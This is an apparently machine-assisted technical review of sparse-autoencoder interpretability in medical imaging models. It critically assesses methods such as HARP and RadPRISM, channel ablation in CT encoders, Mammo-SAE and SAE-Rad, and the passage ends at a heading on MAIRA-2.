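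I87 could also be a population mode, since a feature that tracks seriously ill patients would predict many diagnoses at any hospital. It kept 52 of its 96 associations after adjustment for age, sex, race, body mass index, alcohol, smoking and up to ten other features. But the fixed covariates did not include whether the patient was in hospital at the time, and the automatic adjustment for image features excluded features from reports. Separate analyses did consider liver disease and surgery, using information from other sources, and some associations remained.

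Merlin's training is another possible explanation. *Glyph* selected its outcomes from 1,692 groups of diagnosis codes, the same number that Merlin learned to predict. Glyph's SAEs and Merlin probably trained on the same scans, since both training sets contain 15,331 scans. A feature such as I87 may therefore come more from the diagnosis codes than from the reports. Retraining Merlin without the codes would show whether the feature still appears.

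### Devices and traces of surgery

Glyph also found features for medical devices and the effects of surgery, such as "pacemaker" and "complex post-surgical changes or indwelling medical devices" in the report SAE. Researchers can adjust for these separate features, which is difficult when an embedding mixes devices with disease. When Holland and colleagues compared Glyph with published risk markers, they left out features that mainly reflected the intensity of care.

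However, even when drains have a separate feature, other features may still respond to them. An "abscess" feature might activate because abscess patients often have a drain. The report features also respond to mentions of a device, so they do not show that the image embedding represents the device itself. Researchers could compare patients who have the same finding, with and without a drain.

### When an existing term is a poor standard

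Radiologists could recognise what I76 showed and describe it in ordinary words, but the feature counts as a failure if researchers score features only by how well they match existing terms or reports. The difficulty was that reports did not consistently mention what it showed, not that the language lacked a term. MEDCONCEPT's report check would probably have marked even a correct name for it as Unaligned. By contrast, there may be no known term that fits I87.

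Scores based on existing terms therefore underestimate how many features are meaningful, but an unmatched feature isn't necessarily a discovery. Some of the 47.5% of image features that failed Glyph's test may combine unrelated findings or respond to a type of patient. Holland and colleagues found that even some successful descriptions had to combine several distinct findings.

Researchers could sort the unmatched features by showing radiologists a mix of scans that activate a feature and scans from similar patients that do not, without revealing which are which. If the radiologists could describe a difference and use it to classify new scans, the feature would deserve a name even if no vocabulary had one. A feature that failed this test might still track something real, such as subtle demographic signs, but giving it a clinical name would be premature.

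### Which features return after retraining

A feature that appears in only one training run is also a poor candidate for a name. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues at Harvard's Kempner Institute tested whether features recur across runs in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces* (2025), using four general models, including CLIP and SigLIP. They kept each model fixed and retrained its SAE from five random starting points. To compare two runs, they paired the features one to one so that their directions matched as closely as possible, then averaged the cosine similarities of the pairs.

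The average match across all 4,096 features was only about 0.16. It was 0.92 among the 512 features with the highest "energy", meaning average activation over the dataset, which accounted for 99% of the total energy. The other 3,500 or so can therefore average at most about 0.05, so hardly any of them have a recognisable counterpart in another run.

This matters for rare findings because energy depends on how often a feature activates as well as how strongly. Suppose one feature has an average activation of 1 on the 40% of radiographs that show an effusion, and another has an average activation of 5 on the 0.1% that show a rare tumour. Their energies are 0.4 and 0.005. The tumour feature is much more likely to change from run to run, even though it responds more strongly to its finding.

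If medical embeddings behave the same way, a published feature for a rare disease may have no equivalent when another team trains its own SAE. The original feature could still be a good detector, and others could use it by loading its saved weights. But if an SAE has no feature for a rare finding, we can't conclude that the encoder fails to represent it, because another run might produce one. A linear probe trained on labelled cases would be a better test of the encoder.

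Stability is not evidence of detection either. Population modes such as intensive-care patients can be large groups with distinctive images, so their features are likely to be among the most stable. Dhimoïla and colleagues warn that a repeatable solution may not be correct. Stability also varied with the type of SAE in their tests on CLIP, where the average distance between dictionaries from different runs ranged from 0.07 for a basic SAE to 0.33 for BatchTopK, the type used in the Kempner study.

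Papadimitriou and colleagues found that changing the proportion of images and texts in the SAE's training data had a similar effect to changing the starting point. The less-used features changed, while the highest-energy ones stayed much the same. In medicine, the mix of patients might have a similar effect. Researchers could test this by retraining an SAE on data from different wards and reporting, for each named feature, how often a close match appears and whether the match detects the same finding.

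### Is a feature shared by image and text?

Another way to investigate what a feature owes to image-report training is to check whether it activates on both images and text. Dhimoïla and colleagues base their test on what they call the Iso-Energy Assumption, by which a concept that images and texts truly share should have the same energy in both. They define energy as the average squared activation, and give each feature $i$ a modality score

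$$\mu_i = \frac{E_i^{\text{image}}}{E_i^{\text{image}} + E_i^{\text{text}}}$$

The score is 1 for a feature active only on images, 0 for one active only on text, and 0.5 for one with equal energy in both. The researchers call a feature shared if it scores between 0.05 and 0.95. A shared feature could therefore have up to 19 times as much energy in images as in text, but they report that most scores lie near 0, 0.5 or 1.

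The modified SAE described earlier builds this assumption into training through a penalty. On artificial data with no fully shared features, the penalty made little difference (the match with the true pattern of use was 0.81 with it and 0.83 without), so it did not seem to create false shared features. But on CLIP, too strong a penalty produced features that were active on every input. Such a feature can easily have equal energy in both modalities without carrying information about any particular image.

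The penalty affects what researchers conclude about the model. With ordinary SAEs, Papadimitriou and colleagues found that nearly all high-energy features were active in only one modality, and that pairs of image and text features connected the two modalities. Dhimoïla and colleagues instead attributed the connection to shared features. When they removed the single-modality features, performance at matching images with captions fell by at most 0.021 in five of six models, but by 0.125 in the smaller version of CLIP.

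Part of the disagreement may come from the activation threshold. Papadimitriou and colleagues show that a direction can be almost unrelated to modality and still produce a feature active only on text, because only the text embeddings exceed the threshold. Before calling a medical feature "image-only", researchers should check whether a text feature points in nearly the same direction and activates on the same patients' reports.

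None of these models was medical, but researchers could apply the test to a model trained on radiographs and reports. A feature named "pleural effusion" should have equal energy and also activate on the image and report of the same patient. With equal energy alone, it could activate on images of effusions and equally often on reports about fractures. A feature for intensive-care patients could meet both conditions by responding to tubes in the image and mentions of tubes in the report, so the comparison among similar patients would still be necessary.

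A feature that does detect a clinical finding could also fail the test. If reports rarely mention swollen bowel loops, a feature like I76 would be active mainly on images. Removing all single-modality features to close the gap between images and text would then remove the feature for this visible finding along with those that only mark an input as an image.

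## Training features to follow a clinical vocabulary: HARP and RadPRISM

Most of the methods discussed so far name a model's features after training, without changing them. Researchers can also use the clinical vocabulary during training, so that each finding has an assigned place in the model. HARP, a method for chest X-rays, trains sparse features to match the UMLS concepts in a patient's report. It cut the effective number of features per concept from about 77 to 22. RadPRISM, developed at the Technical University of Munich, learns a separate vector for each of 19 concepts. It recognised those concepts much better than a model trained on whole reports.

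Both results share a weakness already seen with MedCLIP, because agreement with the terms used in training partly measures the training itself.

An earlier model, ConceptCLIP, used concepts on a much larger scale. Nie, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Explainable Biomedical Foundation Model via Large-Scale Concept-Enhanced Vision-Language Pre-training*, assembled 23 million triplets of an image, its text and UMLS concepts from 6.2 million scientific articles. One part of the loss matches whole images with texts, and another matches image regions with concepts. The region part raised the AUROC of zero-shot diagnosis by 3.76%. The paper also reports that clinical experts validated the model's explanations. Their approval shows that the explanations are plausible, but experts could also find an explanation plausible when it relies on a concept that merely accompanies the disease.

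### One finding spread over many features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) might have one feature for small left-sided effusions, another for large right-sided ones, and dozens more that activate weakly on some effusions. This is called concept fragmentation. Together, the features may contain everything the embedding holds about effusions, but a researcher who audits only the one named "pleural effusion" misses what the others contain. If a hospital switched that feature off, the model could still respond to effusions through the others.

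SAE training encourages fragmentation. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) explains that when only a few features may be active, pieces of a concept can reconstruct the data better than the whole concept. It also describes a second cause, which affects SAEs that work on image patches, the small squares into which many vision models divide an image. These SAEs treat each patch as independent, although an object usually covers several neighbouring patches, so the feature for a concept fails to activate on parts of the object. Dropping this assumption improved the recovery of known concepts in 288 of 300 settings on artificial data. The second cause would not affect MedSAE or MEDCONCEPT, which use one embedding for the whole image or scan.

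### The Concept Fragmentation Score

*Auditing Clinical Concept Fragmentation in Sparse Medical Vision–Language Representations*, from the 2026 programme of the machine learning conference ICML, introduces both HARP and the Concept Fragmentation Score. The score is the effective number of sparse features that each clinical concept uses. An effective number converts an uneven spread into the equivalent even one. If $p_i$ is the share of a concept's activation that belongs to feature $i$, a common formula is

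$$N_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

| How the activation for "pleural effusion" is spread | Effective number |
|---|---|
| One feature with all of it | 1 |
| One feature with 70%, three with 10% each | 1.9 |
| Four features with 25% each | 4 |
| 100 features with 1% each | 100 |

Another standard formula, based on entropy, gives 2.6 for the second row, so scores are comparable only if researchers calculate them the same way.

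A low score does not show that a feature detects a clinical finding. Suppose the ward feature from the hypothetical hospital were the only feature active on films with effusions. Effusion would then score a perfect 1, and so would edema and every other finding that used only this feature. Researchers therefore also need to count how many concepts share each feature. A high score is not always a problem, since a radiologist could audit clean features for left and right effusions together.

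*Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) uses "fragmentation" for something closer to the question of detection. It calls a concept fragmented if no consistent direction for it transfers between conditions. Its score is the share of ordered pairs of conditions in which a direction from the first works no better than a random baseline in the second. For example, three conditions (intensive care, other wards and outpatients) would give six pairs. An effusion direction that failed in two of them would score 0.33, however many features it involved.

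### How HARP uses UMLS

HARP is named for its "hierarchy-aligned, report-guided Poincaré" objective. It derives UMLS concepts from each examination's report and uses them as targets for the image's sparse code, meaning its full set of feature activations. The loss compares the code with the concepts for the examination as a whole, so it does not assign individual features to individual concepts.

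The Poincaré part concerns the hierarchy. If every term has two narrower ones, there are 1,024 terms ten levels down, and they need room. A circle of radius 10 has a circumference of about 63 on a flat plane, but about 69,000 in hyperbolic space (at the standard curvature of $-1$), where circumference grows exponentially with the radius.

The Poincaré ball is a map of hyperbolic space inside an ordinary ball. The distance between two points $x$ and $y$ is

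$$d(x,y) = \operatorname{arcosh}\left(1 + \frac{2\lVert x-y\rVert^2}{(1-\lVert x\rVert^2)(1-\lVert y\rVert^2)}\right)$$

The denominator shrinks towards the edge, so distances there are much larger than they look. Two points 0.9 from the centre, in directions at right angles, are 5.2 apart, and the route through the centre is only slightly longer, at 5.9. Trees are similar, because the path between two narrow terms goes up to a broader term and back down. *HCOE* (2026), which embeds clinical codes in this space, placed "endocrine disease" near the centre and detailed diagnosis codes near the edge.

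### What HARP achieved

On MIMIC-CXR patients who were not in the training data, HARP reduced the fragmentation score by 71%, from the baseline's 76.9 to 22.3, without worsening reconstruction. That is still far from one feature per concept. By the formula above, a concept with a score of 22.3 has at most 21% of its activation in any single feature, so an auditor would still have to examine a group of features.

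The baseline also used the clinical hierarchy, so the reduction did not come from adding UMLS to an ordinary SAE. The baseline differed from HARP in two ways: it measured distances in ordinary (Euclidean) space, and it applied the hierarchy to each feature separately. The researchers also tried a version that used the Poincaré ball but still worked feature by feature. This version collapsed, meaning it lost distinctions it should have learned, and its fragmentation score was worse. They conclude that the choice of space and the level of supervision must be evaluated together.

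The failed version shows that hyperbolic space is not enough by itself. It does not show whether HARP needs hyperbolic space, which could be tested with a version that compares whole examinations in ordinary space.

Two studies of other models give reason to doubt that hyperbolic geometry contributes much to HARP. In *Is the Geometry Doing the Work?*, Kim, Kim and Jang (2026) examined seven released hyperbolic vision-language models, all for general images, and found the embeddings so close to the centre that the curved space stretched distances by at most 2.2%. They also cite evidence that ordinary spaces with many dimensions can compete with hyperbolic ones at representing trees. *How Hyperbolic Are Hyperbolic Vision-Language Models?* (2026) found that the curvature of several such models fell to the lowest permitted value within the first tenth of training. HARP may behave differently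 because it applies its objective to sparse codes. Its developers could check this by measuring the same distortion.

The researchers then applied the dictionary to three other collections (CheXpert, NIH ChestX-ray14 and OpenI) without retraining it. Fragmentation fell in all three. Linear probes improved on NIH and OpenI and performed comparably on CheXpert, so the more compact codes did not lose useful information. These results do not show that any single feature detects its finding.

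A hierarchy can also help judge a model's answers. *Measuring and Aligning Abstraction in Vision-Language Models with Medical Taxonomies* (2026) treats a mistake as severe if it falls in the wrong branch of a medical taxonomy, as when a model calls an effusion a fracture. Chest X-ray models with high scores on ordinary metrics were still substantially misaligned with the taxonomy. Fine-tuning on the taxonomy reduced severe errors, but here too the same taxonomy was used both to train the models and to define the errors.

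### RadPRISM: a separate vector for each concept

*RadPRISM* (August 2026) avoids fragmentation by assigning each concept its own part of the model. It uses 323,562 chest radiographs from 203,602 examinations at one Munich hospital. Two board-certified radiologists defined 19 concepts: six kinds of device, the heart, the mediastinum (the space between the lungs) and 11 pathologies. A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, then sorted each German report into passages about these concepts and labelled them.

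The team kept the image encoder frozen and trained 19 queries on top of it. Each query gathers information from the whole image into a vector $v^{(k)}$ of 540 numbers. Training matches this vector with the embedding of the report's passage about concept $k$. The loss is the average of 19 contrastive losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{19}\sum_{k=1}^{19} \mathcal{L}^{(k)}$$

Only examinations with a passage about a concept count towards its loss.

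A model trained on whole reports can match an image to its report by a pacemaker alone. A pacemaker helps much less in RadPRISM, where the effusion vector must match the patient's own effusion passage and not those of other patients. However, the false negatives described earlier remain a problem. About three-quarters of effusion passages report no effusion, so in a typical batch of 256 examinations, nearly 180 of the passages treated as wrong matches for a patient without an effusion would mean the same as the right one.

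Radiologists often mention a device only when it is present or recently removed. The team therefore added sentences such as "No chest drain in place" to some of the other reports, and did the same for selected pathologies when the rest of the report was detailed. This gives the model examples of absence, but for the pathologies the team assumed that an unmentioned finding was absent.

### The gain over whole-report training

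RadPRISM reached an average zero-shot AUROC of 0.868 on the Munich test data. A model that used the same encoders and training reports but matched each image with its whole report reached 0.717. Each average varied by no more than 0.006 across three training runs, so variation between runs does not explain the gain of 0.151.

The team attributes the gain to separating concepts, but the form of the training text may also contribute. The test prompts are short sentences such as "No pleural effusion", which are more like RadPRISM's training passages than whole reports. Merlin's zero-shot results also improved when its training included shorter passages.

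Linear probes, which do not depend on prompts, show a smaller difference, reaching 0.890 on RadPRISM's vectors and 0.859 on the frozen encoder's summary vector. Most of the information about the 19 concepts was therefore available before RadPRISM's training began. A probe on the vector from whole-report training would show how much of the 0.151 comes from better image information and how much from a better fit with the prompts.

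Three radiology residents corrected the language model's labels for 200 reports, and the model's labels had a median F1 score of 0.89 against theirs. The residents also agreed closely with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance) of 0.953 for yes-or-no labels and 0.863 for graded ones. These figures are probably somewhat high, because every resident started from the same model output.

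Alpha for pulmonary edema was only 0.50, but RadPRISM's zero-shot AUROC for it was 0.936, the highest of any pathology. Based on the published percentages, about 440 of the 32,560 test images had an edema label. About 107 were positive, and roughly 70% of the negative labels came from the rule that treats an unmentioned finding as absent. The AUROC may therefore partly measure how well the model separates reported edema from the kind of examination the rule applies to.

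### Tests on radiographs from Stanford

The team also tested RadPRISM on CheXlocalize, a set of CheXpert radiographs from Stanford on which radiologists had outlined the findings. On ten classes that correspond to the Munich schema, RadPRISM's zero-shot AUROC averaged 0.861, with 0.926 for pleural effusion and 0.767 for fracture. CARZero, a model built for zero-shot classification of chest X-rays, scored 0.025 higher on average.

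RadPRISM did better than CARZero on localisation. In the "pointing game", a model scores a hit if its point of highest attention lies inside the radiologists' outline. At the same image resolution, RadPRISM's hit rate was 0.746 against CARZero's 0.172 for atelectasis, 0.600 against 0.214 for pleural effusion, and 0.643 against 0.429 for lung lesions. For an enlarged heart, a higher-resolution version of RadPRISM reached 0.983, about the same as the human reference of 0.972.

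RadPRISM was not trained to localise findings, so these results are good evidence that its vectors draw on relevant parts of the image. The result for the heart is the least informative, because the heart is large and in roughly the same place on every frontal film. A map that always marked the middle of the heart might score almost as well. The test also includes only images that show the finding, so an effusion query that always attended to the base of the lungs could score many hits even if it couldn't detect whether fluid was present.

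For pneumothorax, air between the lung and the chest wall, RadPRISM had an AUROC of 0.973 but a hit rate of only 0.100. There were few cases, and the 95% interval for the hit rate runs from 0 to 0.30. CARZero also had a high AUROC and a low hit rate. The line that marks a pneumothorax is close to the limit of what either model can resolve, and the RadPRISM team suspects both models relied on context, such as chest tubes and differences between the two lungs.

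A chest tube alone is unlikely to explain the score, because by the limit derived earlier, the odds of a pneumothorax would have to be about 1,300 times higher in patients with a tube than in patients without one. A combination of tubes and visible asymmetry is a more plausible explanation, and the asymmetry may be part of the disease.

### The radiologist reader study

Six radiology residents, supervised by two board-certified radiologists, assessed RadPRISM's output on 200 frontal radiographs, 100 from Munich and 100 from CheXlocalize. For each concept, they saw the image with the model's label, its attention map and the most similar passage from the training reports. They judged whether the label, map and passage were each correct, and saw two more passages if the first was incorrect. The table gives the share judged correct for 11 of the 19 concepts, combining both sets of images and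 excluding missing ratings.

| Concept | Label | Attention map | Passage among top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central venous access | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Pacemaker | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Vascular congestion | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Chest drain | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Heart | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Emphysema | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
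| Lung mass | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Pulmonary edema | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Fracture | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| All 19 concepts | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.78 |

Edema had the best internal AUROC of the pathologies, yet the residents rejected about a third of its labels. The two measures are not equivalent, because a label also depends on the chosen threshold. But the residents' judgments are a useful check on the internal result, because they do not rely on the rule about unmentioned findings.

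The residents saw the model's answer before giving their own verdict, which may have made them more likely to accept a doubtful label or map. Only one resident assessed each case, so the study has no measure of agreement between readers for this assessment. The alpha values above come from the separate check of the reports.

Common answers also make high scores easier to get, as with MEDCONCEPT's names. A passage such as "No evidence of pleural fluid" is correct for every patient without an effusion, and the study did not test how often readers would accept another patient's outputs.

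### Which results go beyond the training target?

The evidence differs in how far it depends on the terms and reports used in training.

| Result | Standard of comparison | Independent of the training target? |
|---|---|---|
| HARP's lower fragmentation on MIMIC-CXR | Clinical concepts, new patients | No |
| HARP's lower fragmentation elsewhere | Clinical concepts, other hospitals | Partly |
| HARP's linear probes elsewhere | Prediction, other hospitals | Mostly |
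| RadPRISM's gain of 0.151 | Labels from the same language model, schema and hospital | No |
| RadPRISM's AUROC on Stanford images | Another hospital's labels | Mostly |
| RadPRISM's localisation | Outlines drawn by radiologists | Yes |
| RadPRISM's reader study | Radiologists who saw the output | Partly |

The results that depend on the training target still have some value, because HARP could have failed to reduce fragmentation on new patients, as its feature-by-feature version did. Success shows that the method meets its training objective, but showing that this is clinically useful requires the more independent tests.

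The team tested RadPRISM against CARZero on the independent Stanford images, but did not repeat the central comparison with RadPRISM's own whole-report model there. The Stanford results support RadPRISM as a working model, but the claim that separating the concepts caused the improvement still rests on the Munich labels. Running the whole-report model on the same Stanford images would test that claim independently.

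### Co-occurring findings in the reports

Targets taken from reports can also pass on associations between findings to the features. If many patients have an effusion, an enlarged heart and a catheter together, HARP's target for each of their examinations contains all three findings, and a single feature for this type of patient would help to match them all.

Such a feature could even improve the fragmentation score. If effusion and edema each used four separate features, both would score 4. If training replaced all eight with two features for heart failure, both scores would fall to 2, but neither finding would have its own feature. Some of HARP's reduction from 76.9 to 22.3 could therefore come from merging findings. Researchers could check this by counting how many concepts share each feature before and after training, and by testing the features on patients with only one of the findings.

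RadPRISM separates the text, so a sentence about a catheter does not enter the effusion loss. But every query can attend to the whole image, so a catheter in the image remains a useful clue if the effusion passages for patients with catheters tend to describe fluid.

The passages can also describe the patient's history, like "stable" in the earlier example. For one film with a pneumothorax at the top of the right lung, the closest passage described a "residual" pneumothorax seen "in the lying position".

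The team's evaluations test each vector on its own concept. Researchers could also train linear probes to predict the other 18 concepts from each vector. If the effusion vector predicted catheters as well as the catheter vector did, the two concepts would be separated mainly in name. Even then, the effusion score might not depend on the catheter signal, so researchers would also need to compare the score in otherwise similar patients with and without catheters.

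For pneumothorax, the schema already has the labels needed for a first test, which is to calculate the AUROC on films without a chest drain. A large fall would support the team's suspicion about tubes but would not prove it, because undrained pneumothoraces are often smaller and harder to see.

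## Changing a feature and measuring the effect: CT, mammography and report generation

Most of the tests described so far compare a feature's activation with labels, reports or outlines without changing the model. A feature could pass all of them and still have no influence on what the model predicts or writes. To test for that influence, researchers set the feature's activation to zero (ablation), or raise or lower it (steering), and measure how the output changes.

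If changing a feature changes the output, the output depends on that feature, but the feature may still be a population mode. Suppose an effusion classifier at the hypothetical hospital adds together the ward feature and the detector from the earlier example.

| Feature set to zero | AUROC, all films | AUROC within each group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Ward feature | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Detector | 0.75 | 0.50 |

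Zeroing the ward feature lowers the overall AUROC by 0.06, so the classifier does use it. The effect can even look specific to effusion. If fractures were equally common on all wards, a fracture classifier would give the ward feature no weight, and removing it would have no effect. Only the last column shows that the feature tracks the ward rather than effusion. Within a group, the feature adds the same amount to every film's score, so removing it does not change how the films rank. Researchers who ablate a feature should therefore measure the effect among similar patients, as they would for a correlation.

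### Ten channels per finding in CT encoders

In *Sparse Concept Channels in Frozen 3D CT Vision Encoders*, Nooralahzadeh, Bogensperger and colleagues (2026) looked for findings in the original numbers of an embedding, which they call channels, without training a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Their main model was PILLAR-0, a chest CT vision-language model with 1,152 channels. They repeated part of the work on Merlin, the model whose SAE features MEDCONCEPT named. They link the results to both models' contrastive training.

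For each of the 18 findings labelled in CT-RATE, the researchers took 600 scans and calculated how well each channel alone separates scans with the finding from scans without it. They kept the ten channels with the highest AUROC, a set $S$, and combined them into one score:

$$w = \frac{\mu^{+}_S - \mu^{-}_S}{\lVert \mu^{+}_S - \mu^{-}_S\rVert}, \qquad \text{score}(x) = \sum_{j \in S} w_j x_j$$

Here $\mu^{+}_S$ and $\mu^{-}_S$ are the channels' average values with and without the finding, so a channel counts for more if its two averages are further apart. The researchers call the method training-free because it needs no gradient descent, but it does use labels. They used a separate set of 800 scans to choose the number of channels, and picked ten because it was the smallest number they tried that came within 0.005 of the AUROC for all channels.

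The table gives average AUROCs on 1,564 test scans.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Text prompts, no labels | 0.682 |
| Top channel for each finding | 0.752 |
| Top 10 channels | 0.798 |
| Top 50 channels | 0.804 |
| All 1,152 channels, same weighting | 0.793 |
| Linear classifier trained on about 39,000 scans | 0.833 |

Ten channels match all 1,152 only under this simple weighting, which treats each channel separately and lets uninformative ones add noise. The classifier in the last row also uses the frozen embedding, so the embedding contains more information than the ten-channel scores extract. For pleural effusion, ten channels reached 0.928 and all channels reached 0.944. For lung nodules, ten channels reached 0.734, higher than the 0.683 for all channels.

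On scans from another hospital, the ten-channel average fell to 0.686. The paper gives no score for ten randomly chosen channels, so it is hard to tell whether the information is concentrated in a few channels or spread over so many that almost any ten would score fairly well.

The published channel lists suggest that some of these channels respond to more than one finding:

- Calcified arteries and calcified coronary arteries share nine of their ten channels, which is unsurprising.
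- Pleural effusion and pericardial effusion (fluid around the heart) share six.
- Coronary calcification and hiatal hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up into the chest, share five.

Two random sets of ten would share fewer than 0.1 channels on average. A hernia and a calcified artery look very different, but both become more common with age, so the shared channels may partly track age or something correlated with it. Calculating each channel's AUROC within narrow age bands would test this.

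### What happened when the channels were set to zero

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues then zeroed each finding's ten channels in PILLAR-0's embeddings and recalculated the scores for all 18 findings. The AUROC for the finding whose channels were zeroed fell by 0.0060 on average, and the AUROC for the other 17 fell by 0.00003.

The abstract says the finding's score "collapses", but a fall of 0.006 would lower an AUROC of 0.793 only to 0.787. The paper also gives the ratio between the two effects as about 20, while its figures imply about 200. Both effects are so small that the ratio is weak evidence of how much the classifier depends on the channels.

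The paper does not specify which classifier the researchers rescored. It cannot have been the ten-channel one, because setting all ten channels to zero would give every scan the same score, and the AUROC would be 0.5. Presumably the classifier used all 1,152 channels. If so, the other 1,142 can almost entirely replace the missing ten, so the ten are not "necessary" in the ordinary sense.

The "unrelated" findings include ones that often occur together with the target, because the off-target figure averages all 17 others. The researchers report larger effects between some related findings, such as the two kinds of calcification, or emphysema and atelectasis, but these effects don't show in the average. The 306 off-target results average 0.00003, so they add up to only about 0.009. The two calcification findings share nine channels, so zeroing one finding's set should affect the other finding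 almost as much. If each of those two effects were as large as the average on-target effect, together they would add up to 0.012. In that case, some other findings must have scored slightly better after the ablation, which cancelled part of the harm.

A more informative summary would report the effect on commonly co-occurring findings separately, and the largest off-target effect for each set of channels. The study does not repeat the ablation within patient groups, so it cannot distinguish channels that encode a finding from channels that encode the kind of patient who tends to have it.

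This experiment has another limit as evidence about PILLAR-0. The researchers built the scores themselves as weighted sums of channels, so zeroing a channel only removes its term from the sum. The result describes how their classifier distributes its weights. Intervening inside the encoder, or on an output that the model itself produces, would have given stronger evidence about the model.

For Merlin, they tested classification and compared channel sets but published no ablation results. Ten channels reached an average AUROC of 0.839 over 30 abdominal findings. The paper also compares an F1 score of 0.832 with 0.647 for Merlin's text prompts, but the 0.647 comes from another hospital's scans. Merlin scored 0.741 on its own test data. Some channel sets overlapped here too. The set for the pancreas and spleen and the set for the lower chest shared 43% of their combined channels. The researchers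 attribute this to overlapping anatomy in the training scans, though patients with findings in both regions could have the same effect.

### Mammo-SAE: features with a position in the image

An embedding of a whole scan cannot show where in the image a feature responds. *Mammo-SAE* (Nakka, 2025) therefore used vectors from one step earlier in Mammo-CLIP's image encoder, where each position in a mammogram still has its own vector of 2,048 numbers. An SAE with 16,384 features decomposed these vectors, giving each feature a heat map that could be compared with radiologists' outlines. The study examined two findings, masses and suspicious calcifications, in images from VinDr-Mammo, a public collection of about 20,000 mammograms from 5,000 patients.

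Nakka trained the SAE on a version of Mammo-CLIP fine-tuned to classify suspicious calcifications, then used it on every other version, including the original. Its features are therefore best suited to a supervised classifier, and results from the fine-tuned model should not be read as results of contrastive training.

To choose features for a finding, Nakka averaged each feature's activation over all positions in all images with the finding, did the same for images without it, and ranked the features in each class from highest to lowest average. This ranking favours features that are strongly active everywhere, because it isn't based on the difference between the two classes.

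The interventions used the top $k$ features of both classes together. When Nakka kept only these features and set the rest to zero, about ten were enough to bring the classifier's AUROC nearly back to its original level in several cases. When Nakka instead zeroed the top features and kept the rest, the AUROC dropped sharply once more than ten were removed.

The classifier depends on a small group of features, much more than the CT classifier depended on its ten channels. But these are the most active features in the model, so removing them takes away much of the signal whatever they represent. Zeroing other features with a similar total activation would show how much of the drop comes from removing these particular features rather than from the lost activation. Nakka also changed the features as a group, so the results do not show which of them matter.

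A more specific test compares the heat maps with radiologists' outlines. Nakka drew a box around the most active 5% of each heat map and counted it as correct if it overlapped the outline enough. The table gives the mean average precision for the top ten features of each finding, where 1 means perfect boxes.

| Finding and model | Best feature | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Calcification, original model | 0.085 | 0.033 |
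| Calcification, fine-tuned | 0.278 | 0.107 |
| Mass, original model | 0.053 | 0.028 |
| Mass, fine-tuned | 0.316 | 0.168 |

Some features of the fine-tuned models respond in the right part of the image, which would not be expected of features that only recognised a type of patient or mammography machine. The match is very weak in the original, contrastively trained model. This may be partly because the SAE was not trained on that model's features, so a fair comparison would need a separate SAE for each version.

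Other top features responded to the background. For calcifications, feature 15699 was active in both versions of the model, in images with and without the finding. Nakka takes this as evidence that the model partly relies on confounding regions, but activity alone does not establish that. Mammo-CLIP's classifier is a single linear layer, so a feature that contributes about the same amount to every image hardly affects which images score highest. To show that the model relies on feature 15699, a researcher would have to zero it alone and see whether the predictions change. A background feature that differed between the classes would be more worrying, because it could indicate the machine or clinic where calcifications were more common.

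### Systems that write reports

The remaining studies concern systems that write radiology reports. *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* (Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues, 2024) builds reports from SAE features of an image encoder. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues, 2025) studies MAIRA-2, Microsoft's model for writing chest X-ray reports. *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors* (Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues, 2026), which has the same lead author as the CT study, tries to reduce errors in three such models.

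None of the three intervened on a contrastive embedding, so their results do not automatically apply to models such as MedCLIP or Merlin.

| Model | Where researchers intervened | Contrastive image-text embedding? |
|---|---|---|
| PILLAR-0 | Embedding of the whole scan | Yes |
| Mammo-CLIP | Image features at each position | Originally, then fine-tuned on labels |
| RAD-DINO | Embedding of the whole image | No, trained on images alone |
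| MAIRA-2 | Middle layer of the language model | No |
| RadVLM, LLaVA-Rad, CheXOne | Four layers of the language model | No |

### SAE-Rad: from features to edited images

For their system SAE-Rad, Abdulaal and colleagues trained an SAE with 49,152 features on RAD-DINO embeddings of MIMIC-CXR radiographs. About 14 features activated on a typical image. To name a feature, Claude 3.5 Sonnet read the reports for the ten images that activated it most and described what they had in common. For a new image, Claude combined the names of the active features into a report.

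The paper's sample output shows how this procedure can name a feature after findings that are simply common in the patient population. Claude counted an enlarged heart in seven of the ten reports and an abnormal aorta, usually winding or calcified, in five. It named the feature after both. The prompt encouraged this with its instructions to join several elements with "and" if necessary and to avoid "or". Ten reports with no comparison group are not enough to tell whether the feature detects an enlarged heart, the combination, or simply older patients, in whom all of these findings are common.

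The reports were fairly accurate for a system that needed no fine-tuned language model. SAE-Rad's F1 score, averaged over 14 findings, was 0.343, compared with 0.225 for CheXagent, an earlier chest X-ray model, and 0.416 for MAIRA-2. Copying the report of the most similar training image scored 0.255, so the features contribute more than general resemblance between patients. Some accuracy can also come from text. In a separate comparison, adding the reason for the examination and the patient's earlier reports raised a measure of factual accuracy from 0.327 to 0.385.

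SAE-Rad changed features to edit images. It trained a diffusion model to generate a radiograph from a RAD-DINO embedding. It then raised one feature's activation, converted the result back into an embedding and generated an image from it. Raising the "pacemaker" feature added a pacemaker to the image, and lowering it again removed the device. The paper illustrates the method with only one other feature, an enlarged heart.

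These edits are evidence that a feature's direction affects the right part of the picture. The counterfactual test described earlier does the reverse, editing the image and measuring the feature. The diffusion model learned from hospital images, so it might draw an enlarged heart when the edit is meant to make the patient older. Researchers could look for other changes in the picture, such as a calcified aorta, and feed separately edited radiographs back through the encoder.

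### MAIRA-2: readable features and unreliable steering

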